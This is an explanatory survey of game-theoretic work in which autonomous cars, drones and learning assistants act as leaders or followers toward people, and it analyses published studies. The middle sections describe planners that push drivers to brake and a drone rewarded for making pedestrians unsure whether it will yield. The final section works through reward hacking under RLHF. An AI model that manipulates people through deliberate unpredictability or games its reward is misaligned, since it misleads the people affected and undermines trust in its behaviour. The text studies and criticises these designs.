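The formula comes from *implicit differentiation*, and it saves the planner from solving the driver's problem again for every small change in the car's plan. A standard optimiser uses the gradient to improve the plan. The car then carries out only the first step, observes what the driver did and plans again from the new state, a method called model predictive control.

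In a one-step example, a car in the next lane chooses how far to move over, from $a=0$ (not at all) to $a=1$ (fully), and a driver chooses her speed $h$. She would like to drive at speed 1 but feels safe at $1-a$, and she weighs the two equally:

$$u_H=-\tfrac12(h-1)^2-\tfrac12\big(h-(1-a)\big)^2.$$

Her best response is $h=1-a/2$. The car's payoff is $u_A=(1-h)-\tfrac12a^2$, because the car gains room when she slows down, but moving over directly lowers its payoff. If the planner treats her speed as fixed, the car stays where it is. If the planner leads, the influence term is 1/2, so the car moves halfway over and she slows to 3/4.

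The car is only loosely a leader. In the model, the driver knows the car's whole plan in advance, but a real driver sees only where the car is and how it is moving. The car also replans constantly, so it often drops the rest of its plan at the next step. But it can't immediately undo the distance it has already moved into her lane, and she can see that distance, so the car's position partly substitutes for the commitment in the model.

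### What the cars did

With this planner, the car merged in front of a human driver because it predicted that she would slow down. It also blocked two lanes to get her to move to a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection to get her to go first. These manoeuvres came out of the optimisation; Sadigh and colleagues had not programmed any of them as signals. A poster by Sadigh and colleagues illustrates that a planner that treated the driver as a moving obstacle merged behind her rather than in front.

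In some of these cases the driver's reaction was the goal, and in others it was only a means. If the objective rewards the car's own progress, the driver's braking matters because it lets the car get ahead. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), a longer version of the work, describes targeting specific effects, such as getting a person to switch lanes. The influence term doesn't distinguish between the two, but developers probably should. They will know about an effect they wrote into the objective, but they may not foresee that a reward for fast lane changes leads the car to make other people brake.

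Sadigh and colleagues also ran a user study in which people drove the other car, and the results suggest that the planner can cause the changes it aims for. Sadigh's 2020 overview compares drivers' paths during a lane change when the car planned with and without a model of the driver. The 2018 version adds that planning with the model was more efficient than treating the person as an obstacle.

### Probing the driver

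All of this assumes that the driver reacts. In the merge example, suppose she may be looking at her phone and so stay at speed 1 whatever the car does. If the planner assigns probability $b$ to her being attentive, the influence term shrinks to $b/2$, and the car moves over by $b/2$ instead of 1/2. Information about whether she is attentive would improve the plan.

A car could simply watch her and wait, but an attentive driver and a distracted one look much the same on an empty stretch of road. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, let the car find out by provoking a reaction. They write $\phi$ for the driver's hidden state and $b(\phi)$ for the car's belief about it, which the car updates after each action she takes:

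$$b'(\phi)\;\propto\;b(\phi)\,P(h\mid x,a,\phi).$$

The planner then gets a reward for becoming more certain, on top of its ordinary reward:

$$H(b)-H(b')+\lambda\,r_{\text{goal}}.$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the ordinary goal. The goal term also makes the car avoid collisions while it probes. Sadigh and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by experiment because computing the ideal balance between learning about the driver and acting on what the car already believes is intractable.

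Suppose the car starts with even odds that the human driver is attentive or distracted, which is one bit of uncertainty. If the car stays in its lane, both kinds of driver behave the same, so it learns nothing. Suppose that if it nudges over, an attentive driver brakes nine times in ten and a distracted one twice in ten. If the driver brakes, the probability that she is attentive rises to about 82 percent, and if she doesn't, it falls to 11 percent. On average, the nudge removes about 0.4 bits of uncertainty.

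The experiments used three situations: the car could nudge into the driver's lane on a highway, brake in front of her, or inch into an intersection. To model a distracted driver, Sadigh and colleagues took the reward they had learned from demonstrations and reduced its weight on avoiding collisions. Eight people aged 21 to 26 then drove in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each drove both attentively and while playing a phone game, and encountered both a car that probed and one that only watched.

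The car's estimate of the probability that a driver was attentive averaged 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. Those averages pool the probing car with the watching car, so they show only that the estimates tracked the drivers' actual state. The probing car gave attentive drivers a higher probability of being attentive than the watching car did, and distracted drivers a lower one. All the differences were significant (p < .0001). The test statistics are very large for eight people, presumably because the analysis counted the estimate at many moments of each drive, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than the p-values.

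The car also backed off when drivers were distracted. It returned to its own lane, braked less sharply, or reversed out of the intersection to make room.

Probing gives an AI a reason to influence people that doesn't depend on how they react. The car learns something whether or not the driver brakes, as long as different kinds of driver would react differently. Even an AI with exactly the same payoff as the person could have this incentive, because learning what she is like would help it serve her. Sadigh and colleagues point out that their model keeps $\phi$ fixed, while in reality a defensive driver might become more aggressive when a car probes her. They also hadn't tested whether people would put up with being probed.

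Ward, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Inverse Learning in Stackelberg Trajectory Games*, treat the problem more generally. A leader has a finite list of hypotheses about the follower's objective, and each hypothesis $i$ predicts an average path $\xi^i_t$ for any plan the leader might adopt. The leader picks the plan that best separates the two hypotheses that are hardest to tell apart:

$$\max_a\;\min_{i<j}\;\sum_t\big\|\xi^i_t(a)-\xi^j_t(a)\big\|^2.$$

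The distance gives more weight to differences where the predictions are more precise, and the full objective also penalises abrupt changes in the leader's inputs. In one simulation, a follower pursues one of three rovers, and the leader, who controls all three, has to work out which one. The solution sends the rovers in different directions. In another simulation, a driving assistant suggests a path and infers whether the driver tends to go slower than suggested, faster, or at the suggested speed.

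Across 100 simulated runs, the leader identified the right hypothesis faster than it did with random plans. The gain was orders of magnitude in the pursuit task, but in the driving task it became significant only after about six seconds, because the road limits how differently drivers can behave. Ward and colleagues leave out followers who act deceptively, though a follower who knew that the leader was testing him might have reason to deceive it. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) extends probing to people's goals. Its robots steer a human partner or opponent towards states where her actions reveal her goal.

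### Charging the car for the trouble it causes

*Courteous Autonomous Cars* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2018) observes that selfish objectives did little harm in cars that only predicted other drivers and kept clear of them, because those cars were so cautious. When planners take into account how people will react to the car, the same objectives produce cars that cut people off and inch forward to go first.

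Their remedy keeps the AI-led formulation and changes what the car optimises. In terms of payoffs, the car maximises

$$u_A(x,a,h)\;-\;\lambda_c\,\max\big\{0,\;u_H^{\text{alt}}(x)-u_H(x,a,h)\big\}.$$

The second part is the *courtesy term*. It penalizes the car for however much the driver's payoff falls below $u_H^{\text{alt}}$, her payoff in some alternative world. The car gets no bonus for leaving her better off. Sun and colleagues justify this asymmetry by the finding that people weigh losses more heavily than gains. They chose not to add the driver's payoff to the car's, because the car would then be penalized for troubles it hadn't caused and might become too cautious.

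In the merge example, a driver who best responds loses $a^2/4$ compared with an empty road. If the car's objective penalizes her loss with weight $\lambda_c$, the car moves over by $a=1/(2+\lambda_c)$. Raising $\lambda_c$ from 0 (no courtesy) to 2 reduces this move from 1/2 to 1/4 and her loss from 1/16 to 1/64. The car still makes her slow down a little, because the influence term remains and a very small move causes her almost no loss.

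The simulations by Sun and colleagues show the same pattern. As $\lambda_c$ rises, the car leaves a larger gap when it merges and the human driver brakes less. If she is driving fast enough, the car merges behind her. At a left turn across her path, a selfish car turns immediately and forces her to brake, while a courteous one waits in the middle of the intersection.

Sun and colleagues consider three alternative worlds as baselines. The car is absent in the first, does whatever is best for the human driver in the second, and keeps doing what it was doing in the third. In their simulations, the choice of baseline makes no difference when the car merges or turns left, but it does when the human wants to turn right and the car is coming straight on from her left. With either of the first two baselines, a courteous car slows down and lets her go. With the third, she would have had to wait anyway,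 so the car goes first, with no courtesy penalty.

In the merge example, if the car is already halfway into her lane and the baseline is that it stays there, the courtesy term doesn't penalize staying, so no value of $\lambda_c$ will make the car move back. A courtesy term with this baseline protects people only from new impositions, not from those already under way.

Courtesy to one person can also inconvenience others. In another simulation, an obstacle forces the car to borrow the lane of an oncoming human driver. With a high enough $\lambda_c$, the car first backs up and blocks the vehicle behind it so that the oncoming driver can pass undisturbed, because the courtesy term counts only that driver. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that being courteous to everyone on a busy road is an open problem, and that the weight $\lambda_c$ is hard to set.

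They also asked whether people drive as if their own rewards included a courtesy term. They took 153 lane changes from video recordings of Interstate 80 in California, fitted reward models with and without courtesy to 100 of them, and predicted the other 53. The held-out drives are the better test because an extra feature nearly always improves the fit to the training data. On those drives, the model with courtesy predicted paths that were closer to what people did and left more room for the driver behind. This fits the idea that people are courteous, though a driver who leaves a bigger gap may partly be trying to avoid being hit from behind.

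A harder problem is that the car can account only for harms that its model of the person includes. Inverse reinforcement learning finds only the parts of a payoff that affect what people do. In the earlier flattery example, the user's ratings didn't reflect the harm that flattery did her. An assistant that learned her payoff from those ratings would conclude that flattery doesn't harm her, so a courtesy term wouldn't change its flattery, however heavily it was weighted. The problem is less serious in driving, because much of what drivers dislike also makes them brake or swerve.

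A leader's objective can also include everyone on the road. Sadigh's 2020 overview describes routing autonomous cars when some of their passengers accept longer trips and human drivers choose their own quickest road. In traffic simulations, the average delay in the best equilibrium with these altruistic passengers was a quarter of the delay in the worst selfish equilibrium.

### When both try to go first

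In the models so far, the human driver is always the follower. But at an intersection without signals, each driver may expect the other to yield, or both may hang back. He, Dong and Li (2025) allow for all of these combinations in *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model*, and for people changing their minds partway through.

"Leader" and "follower" have somewhat different meanings here than in the standard model. A follower doesn't know the other driver's plan and picks the option with the best worst case, which usually means giving way. A leader assumes that the other driver is a follower and picks its best option on that assumption. The roles are intentions, so two drivers can both be leaders. Each driver watches the other, updates its belief about the other's role, and tends to switch to the opposite role. If the car behaves as though it will go first, the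 human may come to believe it and yield.

He and colleagues built a planner that predicts how each candidate plan would change the human's belief, and therefore her role, partway through the manoeuvre. They compared a car using this planner with one using only the basic leader-follower model, over 1,000 simulated runs for each case.

| The car's planner | Human's starting role | Car arrives first | Human arrives first |
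|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | Leader | 0% | 100% |
| Basic model | Follower | 97.9% | 2.1% |
| Persuasive planner | Leader | 87.8% | 12.2% |
| Persuasive planner | Follower | 96.4% | 3.6% |

The starting roles largely determine who goes first with the basic model, but they hardly matter with the persuasive planner. Although the human begins as leader, the car still gets her to give way in most runs because its optimisation accounts for how she changes role. We can therefore infer little here about who influences whom from which one is labelled "leader".

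However, all the evidence comes from simulation, and the simulated human follows the same model that the planner uses to predict her. In the table, she always switches once she believes the car will go first. When He and colleagues made her switch only 30 percent of the time, while the planner still assumed she always would, the car went first in 78.1 percent of the runs where she started as leader. An error in the other direction had a much larger effect. When she always switched but the planner assumed 95 percent, the car never went first in those runs. The planner may accept at most a 2 percent chance of breaking its safety distance, so a 5 percent chance that she wouldn't yield was too high. No run ended in a collision. In this design, the safety constraint also limits how much the car tries to influence people, most of all when the planner's predictions of them are uncertain.

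### Do people stay followers?

*Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022) tested what happens to a leading car's influence when people have time to learn how it behaves. The car solved the same two-level problem as in the 2016 work, and its objective explicitly rewarded slowing the human down. It lost a point for each unit of the human's speed and 10 points for a collision. The human earned points for speed and lost 100 for a collision. Apart from staying on the road, which counted only for her, the two payoffs were opposed on everything except crashes. The car could influence her because she lost ten times as many points in a crash as it did.

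Forty-five people took part online and ten in person, not counting those who failed a check that they understood the task. Each participant interacted with the car 36 times, 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The online participants watched the start of an encounter and chose whether to yield or pass. Those in person drove with a wheel and pedals, and Sagheb and colleagues measured how far they got. Participants first practised without the car until they reached expert-level scores, so that ordinary improvement at driving would not affect the results.

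The car influenced people less by their last encounters with it than in their first. Online participants passed it more often (Z = −5.798, p < .001), and in-person drivers got further (t(29) = −5.952, p < .001). The in-person change was significant in all three settings, and the online change was significant in all but the roundabout (Z = −1.155, p = .248), perhaps because online participants rarely yielded there even at the start. The in-person test pools three settings from each of only ten drivers, but the larger online group showed the same overall decline.

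Sagheb and colleagues attribute the decline to drivers anticipating that the car would change lanes in front of them, which let them avoid it or pass it on the other side. The drivers may have been responding better than before, since they could now draw on how the car generally behaved as well as the few metres it had moved so far. The planner wrongly predicted the same reaction on the thirty-sixth encounter as on the first.

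### Keeping people guessing

If predictability weakens the car's influence, a designer can make the car less predictable. Sagheb and colleagues tried three ways of doing this. The simplest adds random noise to the car's actions, within limits that keep it from causing a crash. Another gives the car a bonus for taking the two vehicles through states unlike those of earlier encounters. The last, *belief entropy*, rewards the car for leaving the person uncertain about its objective:

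$$u_A(x,a,h)+\lambda\,H(b_{\text{next}}).$$

Here $b_{\text{next}}$ is what the driver will believe at the next encounter about how the car coordinates with others, for instance whether it tries to avoid collisions at all. The formula resembles the one for probing, except that the car gains by increasing the driver's uncertainty about the car rather than by reducing its own uncertainty about the driver.

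Sagheb and colleagues first ran each controller against five kinds of simulated driver, including two trained to imitate participants from the earlier study. The belief-entropy car slowed every kind of driver more than the standard Stackelberg car or the noisy one did.

They then tested the method using a drone and eleven participants, who walked back and forth across a room to fetch blocks for a tower. The drone flew across their path and tried to get through first. If a person didn't give way, the drone reversed to avoid her, so the time it spent reversing showed how often it had failed to influence people. The standard drone always gave way at the same distance, while the belief-entropy drone switched at random between giving way early and giving way only when the person was close. Each participant met each drone 25 times.

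The standard drone spent significantly more time reversing (t(327) = 13.02, p < .001), though the test counts individual crossings, which came from only 11 people, so it somewhat overstates the certainty. The standard drone also reversed for longer in its last eight encounters than in its first eight, but this difference was not significant (p = .09), so the drone study is weaker evidence of decline than the driving study. The drone study also didn't include a drone that was predictable but always aggressive, so some of the advantage may have come from the crossings in which the drone held its course for longer rather than from the uncertainty.

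The method probably works by making the pedestrian doubt that the drone will give way, which is also what makes it troubling. Suppose going first gains her one point and a collision loses her 100. She should then go first only if she is more than about 99 percent sure that the drone will give way, so a slight doubt is enough to stop her. Sagheb and colleagues acknowledge that such robots may mislead people, and that designers normally try to make robots' intentions clear instead.

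Randomising is not deceptive in itself. The airport patrols described earlier randomise their routes, and they work even if an attacker knows the odds. The belief-entropy drone, however, was rewarded for making people unsure whether it would avoid them, when it always would. If the operator put up a sign saying so, the drone would probably lose a good part of its influence. A useful test for such designs is whether the leader would keep its influence if its policy were described honestly. If it would, that influence doesn't depend on people being wrong about the policy.

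*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) criticises the approach of Sagheb and colleagues for still assuming a best-responding follower, which it considers unrealistic. It also describes a later framework by Sagheb and others that treats a series of encounters as one decision problem, with the earlier methods as simplified cases. BAIT aims to maintain a robot's influence over many encounters by shaping what the person believes. A person who watches such a robot to learn how it behaves therefore sees actions that the planner chose partly to influence what she concludes.

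## The human leads: committing to a way of teaching or giving feedback

A person can also choose her actions partly to influence what an AI will conclude from them, for example when she demonstrates a task or rates an answer. The usual model for this human-led case is the assistance game.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the game under the name in their title. Chance draws a starting state $s$ and a reward parameter $\theta$ from a distribution that both players know, but only the human sees $\theta$. At each step the human picks $h$, the AI picks $a$, both receive $R(s,h,a;\theta)$, and each sees what the other did. An optimal pair of policies solves

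$$\max_{\pi_H,\,\pi_A}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,h_t,a_t;\theta)\Big],$$

where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The human's policy can depend on $\theta$, while the AI's can depend only on what it has observed.

In an assistance game, a robot that watches someone drink coffee every morning receives reward when that person gets coffee. If it instead inferred the person's reward and adopted it as its own, it would try to get coffee for itself. The formula contains no bonus for teaching or learning, but both are still useful because the AI can obtain more reward for the two of them once it knows more about $\theta$.

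Problems in which two players hold different information are usually very hard to solve. This one is easier because $\theta$ is the only thing that one player knows and the other doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a single imaginary planner could solve it by keeping track of the state and the AI's belief about $\theta$, so some optimal pair of policies depends only on these. But the planner and the players have to agree on both policies before the human learns $\theta$, and the paper acknowledges that nobody can program a person to play her half. The players therefore still have to coordinate, even though their shared payoff removes the conflict of interest.

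### Demonstrating as if alone

In the two-phase version of the game, the human first shows the robot something, and the robot then acts without her. In the paper's example, a paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. The robot initially considers every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The human can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and the robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

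Because the payoff is linear in $\theta$, the robot does best by acting as though $\theta$ equalled the mean of its belief. It makes 50 of each when that mean lies between 4/9 and 5/9, and 90 of the better item otherwise.

Suppose she is a literal human, meaning that she demonstrates as if she were acting alone. She makes two paperclips when $\theta$ is above 1/2, two staples when it is below, and one of each when it is exactly 1/2. If the robot sees two paperclips, it concludes that $\theta$ lies between 1/2 and 1. Its mean estimate is 3/4, so it makes 90 paperclips. Reading her this way is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, and it is the robot's best response to a literal human.

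Her best response to this robot is a different matter. She now has to count what the robot makes as well as what she makes herself:

| She makes | The robot then makes | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Two paperclips | 90 paperclips | $92\,\theta$ |
| One of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| Two staples | 90 staples | $92\,(1-\theta)$ |

Making one of each is best whenever $\theta$ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. At $\theta=0.49$, for example, making one of each is worth 0.02 less than making two staples, but the robot's output is then worth 50 instead of 45.9. So the human's literal policy $\pi^E$ is not a best response to the robot's best response to it, which the paper writes as $\mathrm{br}(\mathrm{br}(\pi^E))\neq\pi^E$, with $\mathrm{br}$ for best response.

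The robot doesn't need to change its behaviour when she starts to teach, because one paperclip and one staple still suggest a $\theta$ of about 1/2. The new pair of policies is therefore an equilibrium. Averaged over all values of $\theta$, teaching raises the payoff from 69 to about 69.3. The gain is small because only 11 percent of the possible values fall in the interval where she changes what she does. If she made one of each over a wider interval, for every $\theta$ between 1/3 and 2/3, the average would drop to 68.1, which is worse than not teaching at all.

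Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested a larger version in simulation. A demonstrator steered a robot around a grid in which the reward depended on nearness to 3 or 10 landmarks, and the robot then started from a random square and had to collect reward by itself. The expert demonstrator simply maximised reward. The instructive one chose the route $\tau$ that solves

$$\max_\tau\;\phi(\tau)^\top\theta-\eta\,\big\|\phi_\theta-\phi(\tau)\big\|^2.$$

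Here $\phi(\tau)$ counts the features the route collects, and $\phi_\theta$ is the average count the robot would expect from someone with reward $\theta$. The weight $\eta$ sets how much reward the demonstrator gives up to make her route look typical of her preferences. In one example, the expert went directly to the highest-reward spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. The instructive demonstrator visited both high-reward areas.

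Across 500 random reward functions, instructive routes led to better results on all three measures, one of which was the reward the robot lost by not knowing $\theta$ (F > 962, p < .0001). The demonstrator was a program that knew the robot's learning algorithm, and no people took part, so the experiment shows how much good teaching could help but not how well people would teach. The paper predicts that experienced users will also give instructive demonstrations, and that designers who assume these users give expert demonstrations will therefore be wrong.

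### Who committed first?

The human acts first in each of these interactions, but that doesn't make her the leader. If she demonstrates as if alone and the AI best responds, she leads because her policy is fixed and the AI adapts to it, even though she hasn't chosen that policy for its effect on the AI. If a company ships a robot with a known learning algorithm and she adapts her demonstrations to that algorithm, she is the follower. The company has already committed to a rule that maps her demonstrations to the robot's actions, even though the robot doesn't move until she has finished.

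She leads in the full sense when she picks her way of teaching in the knowledge that the AI will learn how she teaches and reply to that:

$$\max_{\pi_H}\;\mathbb{E}\big[u\big(\pi_H,\mathrm{br}(\pi_H)\big)\big].$$

Suppose the human decides to make staples when she wants paperclips and paperclips when she wants staples. An AI that best responds to her policy knows this and makes the item she wants, so she loses at most the value of the two items she makes herself. An AI with a fixed algorithm that takes her choices literally would make 90 of the wrong item.

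Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran a follow-up simulation that amounts to the designer's version of the leader's problem. They varied $\lambda$, the degree to which the robot expects the demonstrator to act optimally, and let the demonstrator adapt to each value. The robot lost the least reward at intermediate values. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration. When it expects perfection, many different reward functions predict the same route, so the demonstrator cannot show it which one is hers.

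With a shared payoff, both orders of play give the same average of about 69.3 in the paperclip game, but they differ in influence. If the designer leads and the baseline is what the human would do alone, every optimal reading rule changes her behaviour when $\theta$ is near 1/2, so the shared objective creates an influence incentive. This seems harmless, since she makes one of each because it serves her. If the human leads, the robot's later choices can't change a demonstration that is already over. In longer assistance games, the AI also acts while she can still respond, and it may even gain by limiting what she sees.

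### When the AI commits and the human replies

The AI can also commit first and learn from the human's response. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* studies a series of episodes in which the AI announces its policy, the human responds, and the AI uses her response to revise its estimate of the shared reward. Unlike in the previous assistance game, where the human chose an informative demonstration, here the AI chooses an informative situation and the human just does her best in it.

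In the paper's maze, the two players move a cart around a seven-by-seven grid with three prizes whose locations only the human knows. The AI can unlock two doors of the current cell at a time, and the human decides where to push the cart. By announcing which doors it will open in each cell, the AI in effect builds a maze for her, and different mazes reveal different preferences. For instance, if her route through one maze always passes the smallest prize, that maze may not show whether she cares about it.

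If the human responds optimally and the AI can set any odds for where her moves lead, the AI can identify her reward function, apart from its zero point and unit, from her response to a single well-chosen policy. To see why the odds matter, suppose the AI offers her a choice between the middle prize for certain and a coin toss between the best and the worst. If she is indifferent, the middle prize's value to her is exactly halfway between the values of the other two. The AI doesn't know in advance which policy will reveal this much, but it can check any guess about her reward function in one episode.

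An AI that can arrange any odds has enormous power over her surroundings, and the paper calls the assumption very strong. Its algorithm needs less power than that. It keeps every reward function consistent with her responses so far, picks one at random, commits to the policy that would be best if that one were true, and watches how she responds before repeating the process. In simulations, the AI soon did much better than one that saw her respond to only a single policy. This also held when the simulated human made mistakes and the AI saw only her moves. The more the AI can change her environment, the faster it learns what she wants.

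A helpful human can also make learning almost impossible. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Online Learning in Stackelberg Games with an Omniscient Follower*, again let the AI lead, with a human who knows the shared payoff and best responds in every round. In their worst case the payoff is

$$(1-h)\,\theta^\top a+h\,(1-\Delta).$$

The AI picks a direction $a$, and its reward rises as $a$ gets closer to the unknown direction $\theta$. The human picks $h$ between 0 and 1, and with $h=1$ she can secure $1-\Delta$ whatever the AI did. If $\Delta=0.2$, she raises any reward below 0.8 to 0.8 for both players, so nearly every direction looks equally good to the AI. Zhao and colleagues call this the curse of expertise. They compare it to a self-driving car that changes lanes aggressively and never learns that this is dangerous, because other drivers brake.

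The number of rounds the AI needs to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best average payoff grows at least as fast as $(1/\varepsilon)^{(d-2)/2}$, where $d$ is one more than the number of dimensions of $a$. With $d=22$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is on the order of ten billion rounds, ignoring constants. If the human left both choices to the AI, tens of thousands of rounds would be enough.

The value of committing to teach depends on how much her best response already reveals. If the payoff is $\theta^\top(a+h)$ instead, and both players pick directions, her best choice is $h=\theta$ whatever the AI does, so after one clear look at her action the AI can copy it. In the rescue game, a human who wanted to teach would sometimes let a bad action fail. She makes the same trade when she makes one of each at $\theta=0.49$, accepting a small loss now so that the AI does better later. Zhao and colleagues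 leave open how a far-sighted expert should respond.

### Is it safer to assume that she isn't teaching?

An AI that sees a demonstration usually can't tell whether the person meant it as a lesson. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask whether it is worse to read a pedagogic human literally or to read a literal human as if she were teaching.

In their example, a robot knows it may walk on the pavement and has to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal human takes the grass or the pavement with equal probability, while a pedagogic human always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is not allowed, both keep to the pavement. Suppose grass is allowed half the time and the robot sees someone on the pavement. A robot that assumes she is literal puts the probability that grass is allowed at one in three, while one that assumes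 she is pedagogic puts it at zero.

To put numbers on the consequences, let crossing the grass be worth 4 to both if it is allowed and −8 if it isn't. Going round is worth 0, and the robot can ask first at a cost of 1. After seeing her on the pavement, the literal robot asks and the pedagogic robot goes round. After seeing her on the grass, both cross. The average payoffs are:

| | Literal human | Pedagogic human |
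|---|---|---|
| **Robot reads her literally** | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| **Robot assumes she is teaching** | 1 | 2 |

The pedagogic robot does best with the right human and worst with the wrong one. Milli and Dragan prove that no game with a shared payoff can reverse this order. Write $H_0$ and $H_1$ for the literal and pedagogic human, $R_0$ and $R_1$ for the robots that best respond to each, and $U_{ij}$ for the shared payoff when human $H_i$ meets robot $R_j$. Then

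$$U_{11}\ge U_{10}\ge U_{00}\ge U_{01}.$$

The first inequality holds because $R_1$ is the best response to $H_1$, and the last because $R_0$ is the best response to $H_0$. The middle one requires only that a person who tries to teach the literal robot does no worse than if she hadn't tried, so she need not teach well. The proof also requires the human and robot to share a payoff, because it switches between what is better for the robot and what is better for the human.

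The theorem compares only the two mistakes, so it doesn't imply that a literal reading is always better. In the grass example, if a share $q$ of people teach, the literal robot earns $1.25+0.25q$ on average and the pedagogic one earns $1+q$, so the pedagogic robot does better when more than a third of people teach.

Milli and Dragan then tested the literal and pedagogic algorithms on data from an earlier experiment by Mark Ho and colleagues. Sixty participants moved through small grids towards a goal worth 10 points, past tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty. All participants earned a bonus for their own points. Some were also told that another person would watch their route, and that they would earn a bonus for that learner's points too. The algorithms had to guess from each route which colours were safe.

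As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic algorithm, which assumes the person is teaching, did significantly worse with literal people than the literal algorithm did with people who were trying to teach. But the literal algorithm also did slightly better than the pedagogic one with people who were trying to teach, though that difference wasn't significant. The pedagogic algorithm did much better in simulations with model teachers, so the problem must be how real teachers differ from the model.

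Part of the explanation is that not everyone asked to teach did so as the pedagogic model predicts. The literal model fitted 30 percent of them better. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the pedagogic algorithm's accuracy fell to 90 percent and the literal one's barely changed. The pedagogic algorithm was still more accurate, so people must also depart from the model in other ways that reduce its accuracy more. These participants also thought they were teaching a person. They might teach an AI differently, especially one they had used for months.

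Giving the pedagogic algorithm a model that predicted the teachers' routes much better didn't improve its guesses. Milli and Dragan show how this can happen with a small example of nine records, each from a person with one of two goals. One kind of route occurs only with the first goal, and another only with the second. Three records show an ambiguous route, taken once with the first goal and twice with the second. Model M treats the ambiguous route as equally likely under both goals. Model N treats it as twice as likely under the second, but underestimates how often people with that goal take the route that occurs only with that goal.

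M predicts the whole set of records four times as well as N does, but N is better at recovering the goals, because its error concerns a route that reveals the goal under either model. N assigns the true goals a joint probability of 4/27, against 1/8 for M. (The paper prints a different product for N, but its data give 4/27.) So a developer who picks the model that best predicts users' behaviour may not be picking the one that best identifies what they want.

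### Commitments that the AI sees only through samples

A person who leads also faces the problem that the AI sees her actions but not the rule she follows. *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (Karabag, Smith and colleagues, 2023) measures how much this lowers a leader's payoff. The *inferability gap* is the difference between the leader's payoff when the follower knows the leader's strategy and when the follower has to estimate it.

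In the main example, a car leads and a pedestrian follows. The car stops with probability $p$. It gets 0 when it stops, 2 when it drives on and the pedestrian waits, and −8 when it drives on and she crosses. She gets 1 for crossing at once. If she waits, she gets 2 when the car stops and 0 when it doesn't, so she waits if $p$ is above one-half. If she knows $p$, the car's best commitment is to stop just over half the time, which yields about 1 per encounter.

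Now suppose she has seen the car only once. About half the time, it drove on, so she concludes that it never stops and steps out at the next encounter. The car then expects −4. The other half of the time, she waits and the car expects 1. The average is −1.5, although the car's strategy hasn't changed. A car that always stops gets 0, which is less than 1, but the pedestrian understands it perfectly after one encounter, so it loses nothing more.

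Karabag and colleagues prove in several settings that the gap at the $k$-th encounter shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{k}$, and that it vanishes as the leader's strategy becomes less random. In at least one game it shrinks no faster than that, so halving the gap takes four times as many encounters. In simulations of 10,000 random games, the strategies that were best against a fully informed follower did better on average than more predictable ones only after about 45 encounters. In a driving simulator, less random cars also got better results because of how people responded to them.

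The same arithmetic applies when the person leads. Shirali's user has to open tempting items less than 40 percent of the time for the algorithm to recommend valuable ones instead. If the algorithm had her exact rule, she would open them 39 percent of the time and give up as little as possible. But if it has to estimate her rate from only her last hundred decisions, the estimate will be above 40 percent roughly four times in ten, and the algorithm will go back to recommending tempting items. If she opens them 20 percent of the time, that practically never happens, though she enjoys fewer tempting items.

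When leader and follower mostly agree, the leader loses little by being predictable. Karabag and colleagues show that a leader who always plays its part of the follower's favourite outcome loses at most twice the size of the conflict between the two players' payoffs. For someone rating an assistant that mostly serves her well, a plain rule such as marking down every answer without a source is probably better than a subtle one that she applies half the time.

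### The reward's designer as leader

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the follower observes the commitment almost perfectly, because training can query the reward model any number of times. Training therefore has many opportunities to find the reward model's errors.

In the designer-led game that Garrido-Merchán describes, the designer picks the reward model $r_\psi$ and a penalty weight $\beta$, and training responds with

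$$\pi_{\psi,\beta}=\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_\psi]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The KL term measures how far the assistant $\pi$ has moved from an earlier version $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If $u_H(y)$ is what an answer $y$ is really worth to people, the designer's own problem is to choose $\psi$ and $\beta$ so that $\mathbb{E}[u_H]$ is as high as possible under the assistant that results. The follower's problem has a neat solution. Training multiplies the earlier probability of each answer by $\exp(r_\psi/\beta)$ and rescales:

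$$\pi_{\psi,\beta}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(r_\psi(y)/\beta\big).$$

Suppose the earlier version gives useless answers 50 percent of the time, good ones 49 percent, and confident, well-formatted nonsense 1 percent. These are worth 0, 1 and −2 to people. The reward model scores the first two correctly but gives the nonsense a 3.

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Good answers | Confident nonsense | Score from the reward model | True value |
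|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 49% | 1% | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 60% | 3% | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 66% | 10% | 0.95 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 44% | 49% | 1.93 | −0.55 |

As the penalty weakens, the score keeps rising, while the true value rises a little and then collapses. The collapse is reward hacking, though in every row the follower does exactly what the designer's commitment rewards. Garrido-Merchán compares the penalty to a contract clause that limits liability. The penalty makes up for what the designer doesn't know. If the designer knew that the model overrated the nonsense, correcting that one score would work better than any value of $\beta$.

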